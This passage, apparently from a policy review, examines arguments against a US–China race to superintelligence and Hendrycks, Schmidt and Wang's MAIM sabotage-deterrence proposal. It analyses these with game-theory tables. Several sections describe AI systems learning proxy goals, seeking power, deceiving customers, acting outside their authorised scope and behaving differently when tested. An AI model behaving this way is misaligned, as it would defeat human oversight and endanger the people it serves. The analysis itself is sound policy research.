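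The case for racing depends on superintelligence giving its first owner a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman say this would require two things. Military capability would have to leap forward quickly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement with their own projects, or see it coming and interfere. The new system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrents. On this view, superintelligence would be much more like the atomic bomb than the Industrial Revolution, whose technologies spread slowly through many economies.

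These conditions explain why Katzke and Futerman write about superintelligence rather than AGI. A country might benefit from AGI by spreading it through its economy, even if another country built it first. The commission had asked for an AGI programme, so the argument applies to its proposal only if the programme would lead to superintelligence, as Aschenbrenner expected and as the commission's own muddled definition suggests. Katzke and Futerman do not object to the view, which they describe as dominant in American politics, that the United States should keep a general technological lead over China. They think it can do that without racing to superintelligence.

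The case also assumes that states are rational and understand what superintelligence could do. It uses a version of this assumption called defensive realism, a theory in international relations that states seek above all to survive, not to expand. This fits the advocates' own argument that the United States must race to avoid falling under a rival's power. A government that didn't understand what superintelligence could do would not have that reason to race.

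### War before the project is finished

Peace between nuclear powers depends on each side's ability to retaliate. The United States might win an all-out war with China, Katzke and Futerman observe, but it would not accept the destruction of a major American city as the price. In a joint statement of 1990, Washington and Moscow agreed to favour weapons that could survive a first strike, so that neither side would have a reason to launch one. Chinese strategists likewise rely on both sides remaining vulnerable. A system that could find and disable China's missiles would end that arrangement, and the authors derive the danger of war in roughly these steps:

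1. The United States starts a project to build superintelligence, and China learns of it.
2. China's leaders believe, as the American advocates do, that the finished system could neutralise their nuclear forces.
3. They expect to be permanently at America's mercy once the project succeeds.
4. Resistance would then come too late, so they must act before the system exists.
5. A limited attack on data centres or chip factories, by cyberattack, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, might stop the project without provoking full nuclear retaliation. Compared with permanent subordination, they may accept that risk.

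As evidence that rivals might behave this way, the authors cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which players who fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. They add that American advocates give Beijing cause for alarm. Amodei, for example, had written of using AI to secure an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the dominance the United States had after the Soviet Union collapsed.

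Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might race without this risk. China might not have grasped the importance of superintelligence, but then the United States would have no Chinese project to beat. The United States might keep its project secret, but a project of that size would show in energy use, supply chains and the movements of well-known researchers. Or China might think it could win and so prefer racing to attacking. In that case the two countries would be so close that neither could spare anything for safety.

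They dismiss the possibility of an unaware China too quickly. An American government could want to finish before China notices, and Aschenbrenner's essay describes roughly that situation. Tegmark has a better reply, which is that an American race would itself set off a Chinese one.

Aschenbrenner wanted strict security around a single site. Katzke and Futerman argue that security does not solve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal the results, China keeps pace with little effort, and if they cannot, China has more reason to attack. Even the Manhattan Project leaked important information to the Soviet Union. Moving the researchers and computers to one guarded site would also give an enemy a single target. The plan to use part of a lead for safety work requires a large lead, which under these assumptions is what most invites an attack.

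Step 5 is the most doubtful, since attacking a nuclear power could cause the catastrophe the attacker was trying to avoid. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also oppose racing but are less sure that it would lead to preventive war. They think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a programme, and they find it hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over an activity that looks harmless. The danger would rise if one side's AI were visibly improving itself, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They also see a more familiar route to war in Taiwan, where a race would add to the existing dispute because of the island's chip factories.

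These doubts concern real leaders, while Katzke and Futerman assumed well-informed ones. Leaders who think superintelligence is fiction will not bomb data centres to prevent it, but they will not be racing to build it either. The doubts therefore weaken both the prediction of war and the case for a race.

Another objection is that superintelligence would not be decisive. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AGI will not give anyone a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. Nobody could test such a strike beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably and disconnect its systems from outside networks. If Fearon is right, the United States could come second without losing its deterrent, and the strongest reason to race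 disappears. Fear of a strike could still cause a war, however. Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right.

Sarah Kreps draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. She argues that the main danger lies in a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have, and suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Her argument only partly supports a Manhattan Project, because a secret programme would be faster but not more transparent.

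### Loss of control

A country that avoided war would still have to control what it built. Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumption of a decisive advantage makes loss of control worse and more likely, though they do not estimate its probability.

Losing control of a superintelligence would be worse than losing control of a nuclear weapon because the system is assumed to be able to overpower a great power's armed forces. A nuclear weapon does nothing until someone uses it, whereas much of the military value of superintelligence would come from its ability to act on its own. If such a system escaped control, the state that built it would be in as much danger as its enemies.

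The argument about likelihood starts from the speed of progress. To be decisive, the first superintelligence would have to outclass every existing army and every other advanced AI system, including any that rivals might combine against it. Such a gap would most likely come from very rapid improvement, for example through intelligence recursion. Engineers would then have to control systems far more capable than those on which they had tested their methods, with little time to invent new methods. The authors acknowledge that a leader could also pull away gradually, but they think this is less likely to end in a decisive advantage because rivals would see it coming and the technology would spread across borders.

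Katzke and Futerman describe how control could fail even if developers have good intentions. Developers may specify the wrong goal, or they may specify the right one but find that the system has learned a slightly different goal that earned the same rewards in training. A capable system might also seek power, since power helps with almost any goal. Suppose a company trains an AI to win contracts and rewards it whenever a customer signs. The AI might learn to serve customers well or to deceive them, and the two would look the same as long as customers were easily fooled.

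Competition makes these problems harder to solve. Each state has a reason to move people and computing power from control research to making systems more capable, and to choose quicker but riskier methods. The AI Frontiers article adds that military secrecy would prevent the open research and broad collaboration that hard technical problems need. Rendall and colleagues point out that a race would make it harder for American and Chinese scientists to work together on safety. They also worry that the least cautious developer could decide the outcome for everyone, since a system that nine laboratories judge too dangerous to run will still run if a tenth disagrees. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, says that companies are already cutting corners on safety and security under commercial pressure.

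In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report on an incident in which its AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope. Rendall and colleagues cite the report and other investigations as evidence that AI systems seeking rewards knowingly break rules meant to constrain them.

Such disclosures support part of the premise by showing that leading developers cannot yet rely on their systems to stay within set limits, which was mostly a theoretical worry when Katzke and Futerman wrote. The developers could still stop the agents, so this was not a full loss of control. The disclosures also do not show that racing was the cause, because nobody can observe the same laboratories working without competitors. OpenAI paused some of its training that summer, so competition does not always prevent a developer from slowing down. But a state project would add military secrecy and a foreign enemy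 to the existing commercial pressure. Successful tests are also less reassuring than they once were. Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced systems can frequently tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result.

### The threat to liberal democracy

Aschenbrenner and Amodei wanted the United States and its allies to win the race so that authoritarian states would not. Katzke and Futerman reply that an American victory could destroy democracy at home. If a system can defeat every foreign army, it can also defeat the American one. Whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project director or a part of the security establishment, would have a decisive advantage over Congress, the courts and the police. That would make a coup much easier and leave democracy dependent on the goodwill of a few people.

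Aschenbrenner had counted on officers to refuse illegal orders. Katzke and Futerman answer that an army can refuse because it is made up of many people with consciences, while a superintelligence would refuse only if its designers made it put constitutional or moral principles above its operators' instructions. Nobody yet knows how to write such principles or make an AI system follow them, and working that out takes time and public debate, which a secret crash programme would not allow.

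Part of this danger would exist without a race. A private company that built superintelligence slowly would hold the same power over the country, which was one reason Aschenbrenner wanted the government to take charge. The specific harm from racing is the loss of time and openness. Aschenbrenner could also point to the role his plan gives Congress, although overseeing the people who run a programme is of limited use against a system that could overpower the overseers.

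The argument also goes beyond defensive realism. A state can survive after losing its democracy, so a government concerned only with national survival might not count that loss as a defeat. The loss would matter a great deal to advocates such as Amodei, who justify the race by the kind of government they want to protect.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 online post, rejects an argument that an advocate may make even after accepting all three dangers. The argument is that the United States has no choice, because China will go on if it stops, and a Chinese superintelligence would be worse. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced.

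Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each state likes mutual restraint best and races only if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would rather race even if its rival stopped, but they think that in this case it would rather stop too, because racing alone still brings the risk of war, loss of control and tyranny at home.

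In a prisoner's dilemma, the only stable outcome is for both states to race. A trust dilemma has a second stable outcome, mutual restraint, because neither state gains by racing if the other is restrained. But if both are already racing, neither gains by stopping alone, so the problem is to reach mutual restraint, the better outcome, and maintain it.

The payoffs below are illustrative, not estimates. They are for one state, and its rival faces the same ones. Racing alone brings 5 if all goes well and −5 if it ends in disaster, which has probability *p*. Its expected value is therefore 5(1 − *p*) − 5*p* = 5 − 10*p*.

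| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 5 − 10*p* | 1 |

If the rival races, the state should race too, since racing is worth 1 and restraint is worth 0. If the rival restrains itself, the best choice depends on *p*, the risk of disaster. When *p* is 0, racing alone is worth 5, more than the 4 from mutual restraint, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *p* exceeds 0.1, racing alone is worth less than 4, so mutual restraint is stable and the game is a trust dilemma.

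The state must still guess what its rival will do. If the rival restrains itself with probability *q*, restraint is worth 4*q* and racing is worth *q*(5 − 10*p*) + (1 − *q*). Restraint is better when 10*pq* > 1, or *q* > 1/(10*p*).

| Probability of disaster, *p* | Value of racing alone | Restrain if the rival's probability of restraint, *q*, exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | never: race regardless |
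| 0.1 | 4 | never: at best a tie, if restraint is certain |
| 0.2 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1/5 |

At *p* = 0.2, a state that is 60 percent sure of its rival's restraint gets 2.4 on average from restraint and 2.2 from racing. If it is only 40 percent sure, it gets 1.6 from restraint and 1.8 from racing. The greater the danger, the less sure a state needs to be of its rival's restraint before it will restrain itself. The evidence about whether China is racing, which Lovely had found very thin, affects the calculation through *q*.

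The gap is much wider in Katzke and Futerman's own example. Each state gets 10 from mutual restraint, 2 from racing alone, 1 from mutual racing and 0 from restraint while the rival races. (The printed table fits their text only if the column player's payoff comes first, the reverse of the usual order.) With these numbers, a state should restrain itself if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. They say their analysis holds even if states prefer mutual restraint only mildly. The stable outcomes do stay the same, but a state with a mild preference needs far more confidence in its rival's restraint before it should restrain itself.

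They also give an example in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance, outcomes it considers equally bad. A state that cares only about its own survival will then go ahead, despite the risk to everyone. The physicist Arthur Compton disagreed with this kind of reasoning. Discussing whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, he said that Nazi slavery would be better than a chance of ending mankind. Katzke and Futerman do not ask governments to be so selfless. In their example, an agreement that brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent would be enough to change the decision.

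### What the competing models show

The strongest challenge to the trust dilemma concerns the size of *p*, which Katzke and Futerman do not estimate. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, models two countries that must each choose between a normal pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. When the benefits of coming first exceed the perceived risks of speeding up, both countries tend to speed up. When the perceived risks exceed the benefits, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable.

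This result fits the illustration, in which the same payoffs produce either game depending on how great the danger is. But unlike Katzke and Futerman's model, the RAND model assumes that exactly one country will certainly develop AGI, so its players can slow down but cannot agree to leave AGI unbuilt, the outcome Katzke and Futerman want. The country that comes second also receives a positive payoff from using the technology. These features make the model better suited to economic competition than to a contest in which the loser loses its independence.

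Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow states to pause. Racing in their model carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and call the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence *C*. For two equally capable states, their formulas reduce to two thresholds:

- A state should pause if its rival pauses when *C* ≥ ½ × *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) − 1.
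- It should pause even if its rival races when *C* ≥ ½ × *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (e^*B* − 1) − 1.

Here *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 for none to 1 for winner takes all, and *s* is the chance that a racer who wins avoids catastrophe, set at 0.85. *B* measures the speed gained by racing, and equals (1 − *s*) divided by the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. With *W* at 1 and uncertainty at 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 each should pause whatever the other does. Greater uncertainty or a smaller winner's advantage lowers both thresholds.

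A government that believed in the 15 percent risk would have reason to accept a mutual pause, since human extinction would surely be more than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Roussel and colleagues derive the 15 percent figure from surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of disasters on this scale. Other leaders may find the estimate far too high.

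In this model, agreement is harder when the states are unequal. The leading state may be willing to pause if it fears catastrophe, while the state behind sees a chance to overtake it and keeps going. China was behind the United States in 2024, which could therefore be a reason for the United States to be cautious about a pause. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. They cite expert statements, new government safety institutes, and a survey in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The survey measures public opinion and came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition and employs two of the co-authors. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

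A danger that builds up slowly is harder to act on than a single gamble. In the game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the unsafe choice scores higher in every round. Each player gets 59 if both always play safe, and 68 multiplied by the chance of survival if both always play unsafe. Playing safe is therefore better once the risk of ruin passes about 13 percent, but the next unsafe step still looks attractive each time. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, likewise finds that adding cumulative existential risks to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

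All these models treat a state as one person with one set of interests. An early reader of Katzke and Futerman objected that mutual restraint might be best for the citizens of both countries while racing alone is best for the state as a rational actor. Another reader thought that commercial incentives at home could overwhelm the shared interest in restraint and turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues similarly concede that an American president, who faces elections every four years, may prefer policies that bring results sooner.

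The objection is especially serious for the argument about democracy. Katzke and Futerman count the concentration of power as one of three dangers, one that comes with winning, but the leaders who decide whether to race may expect to hold that power themselves and see it as a benefit. War and loss of control would threaten these leaders too, so those dangers give them a stronger reason for restraint than the fear of tyranny does.

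### Can states verify restraint?

In a trust dilemma, each side needs reason to believe that the other is holding back. Public promises help a little, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a threat to a state's survival. Verification changes what each state knows without changing the payoffs. A state has less to gain from starting a project if it expects its rival to detect the project and then race as well.

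The authors draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman to explain why few arms control agreements succeed. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but if they see too much they learn military secrets. An inspector who confirms that an air base has no missiles of a banned type may find out which missiles it does have. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later identified two features of a technology that ease the problem: inspectors can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and it is not integrated into the wider economy and armed forces.

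Katzke and Futerman agree that AI in general lacks both features, so they expect a treaty covering all AI to fail. They think superintelligence is different because a project to build it would need the very largest data centres and identifiable chips, and because nobody has it yet, so no factory or army depends on it. States could keep the computers that run military AI apart from those that train the largest models, so that inspectors of the training computers would learn little about the military ones. States could also watch for construction with satellites and other remote surveillance, and use outside auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips as further checks.

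These checks would not have to be perfect, because a state can tolerate a fair chance of being deceived if mutual restraint is worth far more than a race, as the illustration shows for high values of *p*. Katzke and Futerman also think that shared awareness of the danger would make harsh enforcement unnecessary. They reject the view, which they attribute to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that a treaty must rest on a willingness to bomb illegal data centres. In AI Frontiers they propose that the United States and China begin with talks between officials and technical experts, and perhaps later create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

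Katzke and Futerman rely on a theory developed partly by Vaynman and Volpe, who are less hopeful about AI. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone", where monitoring would have to reach deep into military and economic secrets. They propose that a cartel of leading states and companies enforce standards making military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example through distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. This does not refute Katzke and Futerman, who had already excluded AI in general from their argument, but it makes their case depend more on the claim that a superintelligence project would be distinguishable from the rest of the industry.

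The claim that a secret project could be identified by its size is the weakest part of the argument. Early readers pointed out that ordinary AI may improve smoothly until it becomes superintelligence, with useful products sold at every stage. The same chips and data centres would train both. Satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show whether its machines are training a customer-service system or the successor to the world's most powerful model. The AI Frontiers article itself mentions Stargate, a privately funded American venture whose investors had promised between $100 billion and $500 billion for data centres and other infrastructure. Inspectors would therefore need to know what the machines were computing, which again conflicts with commercial and military secrecy.

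A centralised state might also hide the machines. One reader suggested that China could put them inside an existing steel plant, where heavy electricity use would not look suspicious, and noted that DeepSeek had trained strong models with limited hardware. Inspectors could still track chip purchases, cooling equipment and the movements of researchers, and the more computing power superintelligence requires, the harder it would be to hide. If hiding it were easy, Katzke and Futerman's argument about war would also be weaker, because it assumes that China would notice an American project.

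Aschenbrenner objected that under a treaty, a state that discovered cheating late could never catch up. Katzke and Futerman answer that a rational state would not want to cheat, because winning alone is so dangerous. Their answer works only if both governments believe in the danger. A leader who thinks his engineers can control superintelligence still has an incentive to cheat, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and inspections would have to catch him early enough for others to respond.

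Katzke and Futerman acknowledge in a footnote that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power required. Rendall and colleagues think such improvements are likely, in the long run, to let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. Inspectors could then no longer detect such projects by looking for giant data centres.

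## March 2025: deterrence as the alternative to a Manhattan Project

Katzke and Futerman had argued that China might attack an American superintelligence project before it succeeded. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the same prediction in *Superintelligence Strategy* and based a policy on it. They reasoned that if rivals will disable any project that could let another state dominate them, fear of sabotage can stop states from attempting one. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

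Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI models. Hendrycks explained their timing on the Lawfare podcast, in *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He said new models that reason step by step were improving quickly and officials might soon need a strategy. He added that the contest between the United States and China had become much closer, which undermined the plan of building a large lead and then telling other countries what to do. DeepSeek had released R1 two months earlier.

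### The case against a superintelligence project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare several strategies for superintelligence. In one, which they call monopoly, a single project gains sole control of advanced AI. They put the commission's proposed Manhattan Project in this category, along with a less popular proposal for an international consortium modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

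*Superintelligence Strategy* describes the American project as a desert compound staffed by top researchers and supplied with AI chips under the Defense Production Act. This is closer to Aschenbrenner's plan than to the commission's, which asked for contracts and priority ratings, did not mention a compound, and named AGI as the goal, not superintelligence. A programme spread across several companies would offer no single target and would look more like ordinary business. But its data centres would still be easy to see, and a government that announced it was "racing to" AGI would have revealed their purpose to its rivals.

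The three authors first object that nobody could hide such a project. They call the facility "easily observed by satellite and vulnerable to preemptive attack". Hendrycks added in the interview that people would notice if several hundred leading researchers suddenly went missing. The Army kept the original Manhattan Project secret from Congress, but there were no satellites then.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also argues that spies would get inside a Manhattan Project. It predicts that a large fraction of the researchers would be Chinese nationals, because the field depends on them. Hendrycks estimated that they made up more than 10 percent of the top researchers at American AI companies. He did not accuse them of spying, but said that Beijing could put pressure on them through relatives in China or when they travelled home. He also thought that a foreign intelligence service could learn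 most of what a company was doing by breaking into its internal messaging system.

Aschenbrenner had seen the same weakness and wanted a state project to remove it through strict security. Hendrycks thought this would fail because security good enough to keep out a superpower would take many years to build, and the companies would lose much of their workforce if they excluded Chinese researchers or required clearances for everyone. He also thought total secrecy would make the rivalry more dangerous, because a government that cannot see what its rival is building may assume the worst.

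The main objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* is that China would try to stop the project. "The Manhattan Project assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide," the paper says, where "omnicide" means the killing of everyone. Like Katzke and Futerman, it predicts that China would act before the project succeeded, and it adds that China would have the same reason to prevent an American loss of control. The push for a superweapon would then provoke the hostility it was supposed to make irrelevant.

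They are equally doubtful about a voluntary moratorium. States want the capabilities that make superintelligence dangerous, and without verification each side would suspect the other of working in secret and continue its own work. "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged," they write. Katzke and Futerman, who also oppose a Manhattan Project, agree about the risk of attack but had expected a shared understanding of the danger to persuade states to hold back without harsh enforcement.

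### How a project could end

*Superintelligence Strategy* includes a branching diagram of the possible results of an American superintelligence project. The branches depend on whether China sabotages the project, which country gets ahead, whether the leader keeps control of intelligence recursion, and whether the recursion yields a superweapon.

| China's response | Country ahead | Control of the recursion | Superweapon | Result |
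|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | – | – | – | Escalation |
| No sabotage | United States | Lost | – | Omnicide |
| No sabotage | United States | Kept | Yes | China crushed |
| No sabotage | United States | Kept | No | Escalation |
| No sabotage | China | Lost | – | Omnicide |
| No sabotage | China | Kept | Yes | United States crushed |

If China sabotages the project, the United States loses its investment and has to decide how to answer an attack on its own territory. If China leaves the project alone, the United States may still lose a race that the project helped to start, either because China steals the results or because China's own effort goes better.

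The leading country must then keep control of the AI's recursive self-improvement. If it fails, the result is the same whichever country was ahead. If it succeeds and obtains a superweapon, it can crush its rival, which is the only outcome in which the American project does what its advocates want.

*Superintelligence Strategy* singles out the case in which the United States escapes sabotage, outpaces China and keeps control of its AI, but never achieves superintelligence or a superweapon. The balance of power hardly changes, but Beijing condemns the attempt to gain a monopoly as a severe escalation. The United States suffers the diplomatic consequences of a bid for dominance and gains almost nothing. A Chinese lead that produced no superweapon would presumably end in much the same way.

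*Superintelligence Strategy* calls extreme escalation the typical outcome of such a project and omnicide the worst foreseeable one. But it gives no probabilities for the branches, and a list of possible endings cannot show which is typical. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates. They assume the same chance at each of four steps: the project escapes sabotage, the United States gets ahead, the leading country keeps control, and the recursion yields a superweapon. They also assume that the chances of keeping control and of getting a superweapon don't depend on which country leads, and that a lead without a superweapon always ends in escalation.

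| Chance at each step | China crushed | United States crushed | Escalation | Omnicide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 6% | 63% | 25% |
| 70% | 24% | 10% | 45% | 21% |
| 90% | 66% | 7% | 18% | 9% |

At 70 percent confidence in each step, escalation is the most common result, and America prevails in fewer than one case in four. At 90 percent, it prevails in about two cases out of three. An advocate has to be about 84 percent confident in every step before an American victory becomes more likely than not, and even the optimistic estimate in the bottom row includes a 9 percent chance that everyone dies.

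High confidence at all four steps is also hard to justify, because what makes one step more likely can make another less likely. A large American lead makes it more likely that the United States will stay in front, but gives China more reason to attack. Very fast recursion makes a superweapon more likely, but leaves less time to keep control. Someone who expects superintelligence to arrive suddenly enough to be decisive should therefore worry more about control than someone who expects slow progress. The diagram is weakest at its opening branch, because an advocate who doubts that China would attack can dismiss much of the predicted escalation.

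### Why rivals would sabotage a project

MAIM is meant to deter a bid for dominance through intelligence recursion. In the interview, Hendrycks imagined a developer running up to 100,000 AI researchers at once, each 100 times faster than a human, and supposed that this might produce superintelligence a year later. He added that the three most cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, all thought people might lose control of it.

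A rival government's survival is at risk whether or not the developer keeps control of its AI. If the developer loses control, the AI threatens the rival along with everyone else. If the developer keeps control, it can turn a vastly stronger AI against the rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities" and will disable a threatening project before it is finished.

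This reasoning doesn't cover every dangerous capability. Frazier, the interviewer, suggested that an AI with expert skill in cyberattacks or biological weapons might be enough to trigger sabotage. Hendrycks thought some cyber capabilities might, but that biological weapons would more likely lead the superpowers to cooperate, since such weapons mainly help terrorists and weak states, which no superpower wants to see armed. He considered the most destabilising capabilities to be those that threaten a nuclear deterrent, such as AI that can locate submerged submarines or mobile missile launchers.

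Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on governments fearing the outcome even if they win the race alone, so it cannot persuade a president who is confident that American engineers can control superintelligence. The threat of sabotage can still deter that president, who may worry that China will wreck the project. If the president values racing alone at 5, mutual restraint at 4 and a wrecked project at 0, restraint is the better choice once the chance of successful sabotage exceeds one in five, provided that China also holds back.

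In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, broke the argument into three steps: China expects to be almost powerless if only the United States has superintelligence, China therefore sabotages American development, and the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. The same logic could apply with the countries reversed, or with Russia in China's place. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason to attack, because it cannot compete in AI by other means.

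Delaney also distinguishes predicting that this will happen from recommending that governments help it along. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do both. They call MAIM the default regime and say it needs no lengthy treaty negotiations, only that states "collectively recognize their strategic situation". States were far from doing so in March 2025, so MAIM was a forecast of what informed governments would do rather than a deterrent already in force. Hendrycks told Frazier that he was describing where the world might be later, and that the idea was probably not yet on Beijing's radar. He expected leaders to accept it as AI agents improved and as more of them adopted the view, which Schmidt calls the San Francisco school, that very powerful AI could arrive within the decade.

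### From espionage to open attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of hostile actions that starts with spying, and it calls the steps beyond spying "maiming attacks." A state would start at the bottom and escalate only if milder measures failed.

1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies learn what a rival's developers are building and how far they have got.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers quietly interfere with the work, so that the finished AI performs worse than its developers expected.
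3. **Open cyberattack.** The attacker disrupts a data centre or its power supply in a way that the victim can see.
4. **Physical attack.** The attacker strikes the data centre or the power plant that serves it.
5. **Wider hostilities.** The attacker hits many data centres or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* cites Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged machinery in Iran's uranium enrichment programme, as a precedent for covert sabotage. It predicts that such attacks would cause little diplomatic trouble, partly because training a large AI model is unpredictable even without interference and engineers might blame a failure on bad luck. It describes physical attacks as probably unnecessary.

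Deniable sabotage can delay a project without starting a war, but it deters only if the other side knows about the threat. If American engineers blamed every failure on their own mistakes, Washington would have no reason to stop trying. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge. In practice, a government would have to reveal that it could sabotage a project while concealing its role in any particular incident, or escalate to attacks that the victim could not mistake for accidents.

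The threat also depends on the project being hard to protect. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that no one can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. A state could bury it, but construction might take three to five times as long as usual, adding several years, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Engineers would have to cool the world's largest supercomputer underground, and could hardly expand the site if the next model needed ten times as many chips. Meanwhile, rivals could sabotage the construction, recruit insiders, or threaten other valuable assets until the government gave up.

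### Keeping the standoff stable

Although *Superintelligence Strategy* calls MAIM the default, it argues that governments still have to maintain it. The United States and the Soviet Union also became vulnerable to each other without planning it, and then worked to preserve the balance. The paper's main example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the two powers limited their own defences so that neither could hope to survive a nuclear war it had started. The paper similarly proposes that states agree not to fortify their largest data centres, since even a rumour of fortification could alarm a rival.

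Several of their other measures are meant to keep sabotage from growing into war. They propose that states make the steps of escalation clear in advance, so that none mistakes a limited cyberattack for a general offensive. States should also improve their ability to spy on and disrupt AI projects electronically, because a government with good cyber weapons has less need for missiles. Large data centres should be built far from cities. Nuclear planners came to favour targeting military bases instead of population centres, and Hendrycks applies the principle to power supplies too. If a data centre's power plant also serves a city, an attack on the project can cut off power to people's homes.

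Rivals must also be able to tell a bid for superintelligence from ordinary commercial use of AI, or a state might attack data centers that were only answering customers' questions. The authors suggest that the threat of attack gives states leverage to demand inspections, which would supplement espionage. They compare these inspections to the Open Skies Treaty, under which members let unarmed aircraft fly over their territory to show that they weren't hiding missile deployments.

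Inspections raise a problem that Katzke and Futerman had taken from arms control theory: an inspector who sees enough to catch cheating may also see secrets. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using AI systems as inspectors. They would examine code and commands inside the data centre and report only whether the operators were keeping to their declared limits, whereas a human inspector would remember everything he saw. The paper describes the idea as speculative but increasingly plausible. Both governments would still have to trust the inspecting AI, including its ability to resist tampering by whoever controlled the building.

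If inspection worked, states could rely less on spies and sabotage. States that hope to benefit from more capable AI would have a reason to accept verification, since it would make attacks on their projects less likely. *Superintelligence Strategy* also mentions joint off-switches, which would let several states halt a project together instead of one attacking it alone. The standoff is not meant to last for decades. Hendrycks said that development of superintelligence might eventually go ahead, though much later, under multilateral arrangements with a clear sharing of the benefits. MAIM is supposed to delay superintelligence and create pressure for an agreement on how to build it, not to ban it for good.

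### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power can attack the other without facing ruin itself. Hendrycks told Frazier that he chose the acronym largely for that echo and that the two situations differ in many ways. The authors present MAIM as an additional vulnerability that would exist alongside nuclear deterrence.

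Although the details differ considerably, in both cases a state gives up an attempt at domination because it expects its rival to block the attempt or inflict too much harm in response. The authors consider complete disarmament unstable in both, and think each arrangement requires rational governments and some shared understanding of the danger.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes the response | A nuclear attack | A project that could lead to dominance or loss of control |
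| Threatened response | Devastating retaliation | Sabotage of the project, with worse to follow if necessary |
| Timing | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What must remain vulnerable | Each country as a whole | Its largest AI projects |
| Civilian use of the technology | Nuclear power, separate from warheads | The same data centres can serve customers |

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence most in its timing. A government whose nuclear forces can survive an attack can wait until it knows that an attack has happened. Under MAIM, waiting for proof of superintelligence would be too late, so a government must act on a forecast about somebody else's research. But MAIM's threat is easier to believe, because a state might disrupt a training run without killing anyone, whereas carrying out a nuclear threat could mean national suicide.

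Hendrycks also offered a less dramatic comparison. He said China could probably bring down part of the American power grid but refrains because the United States could do the same in return and because the two economies depend on each other. This example is closer to MAIM in its methods, since both involve cyberattacks, but the same concerns would also discourage a government from attacking data centres. Hendrycks expects the prospect of a rival's superintelligence to outweigh them. The main dispute about MAIM that spring and summer was whether a government would risk such an attack, and whether its rival would back down.

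### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

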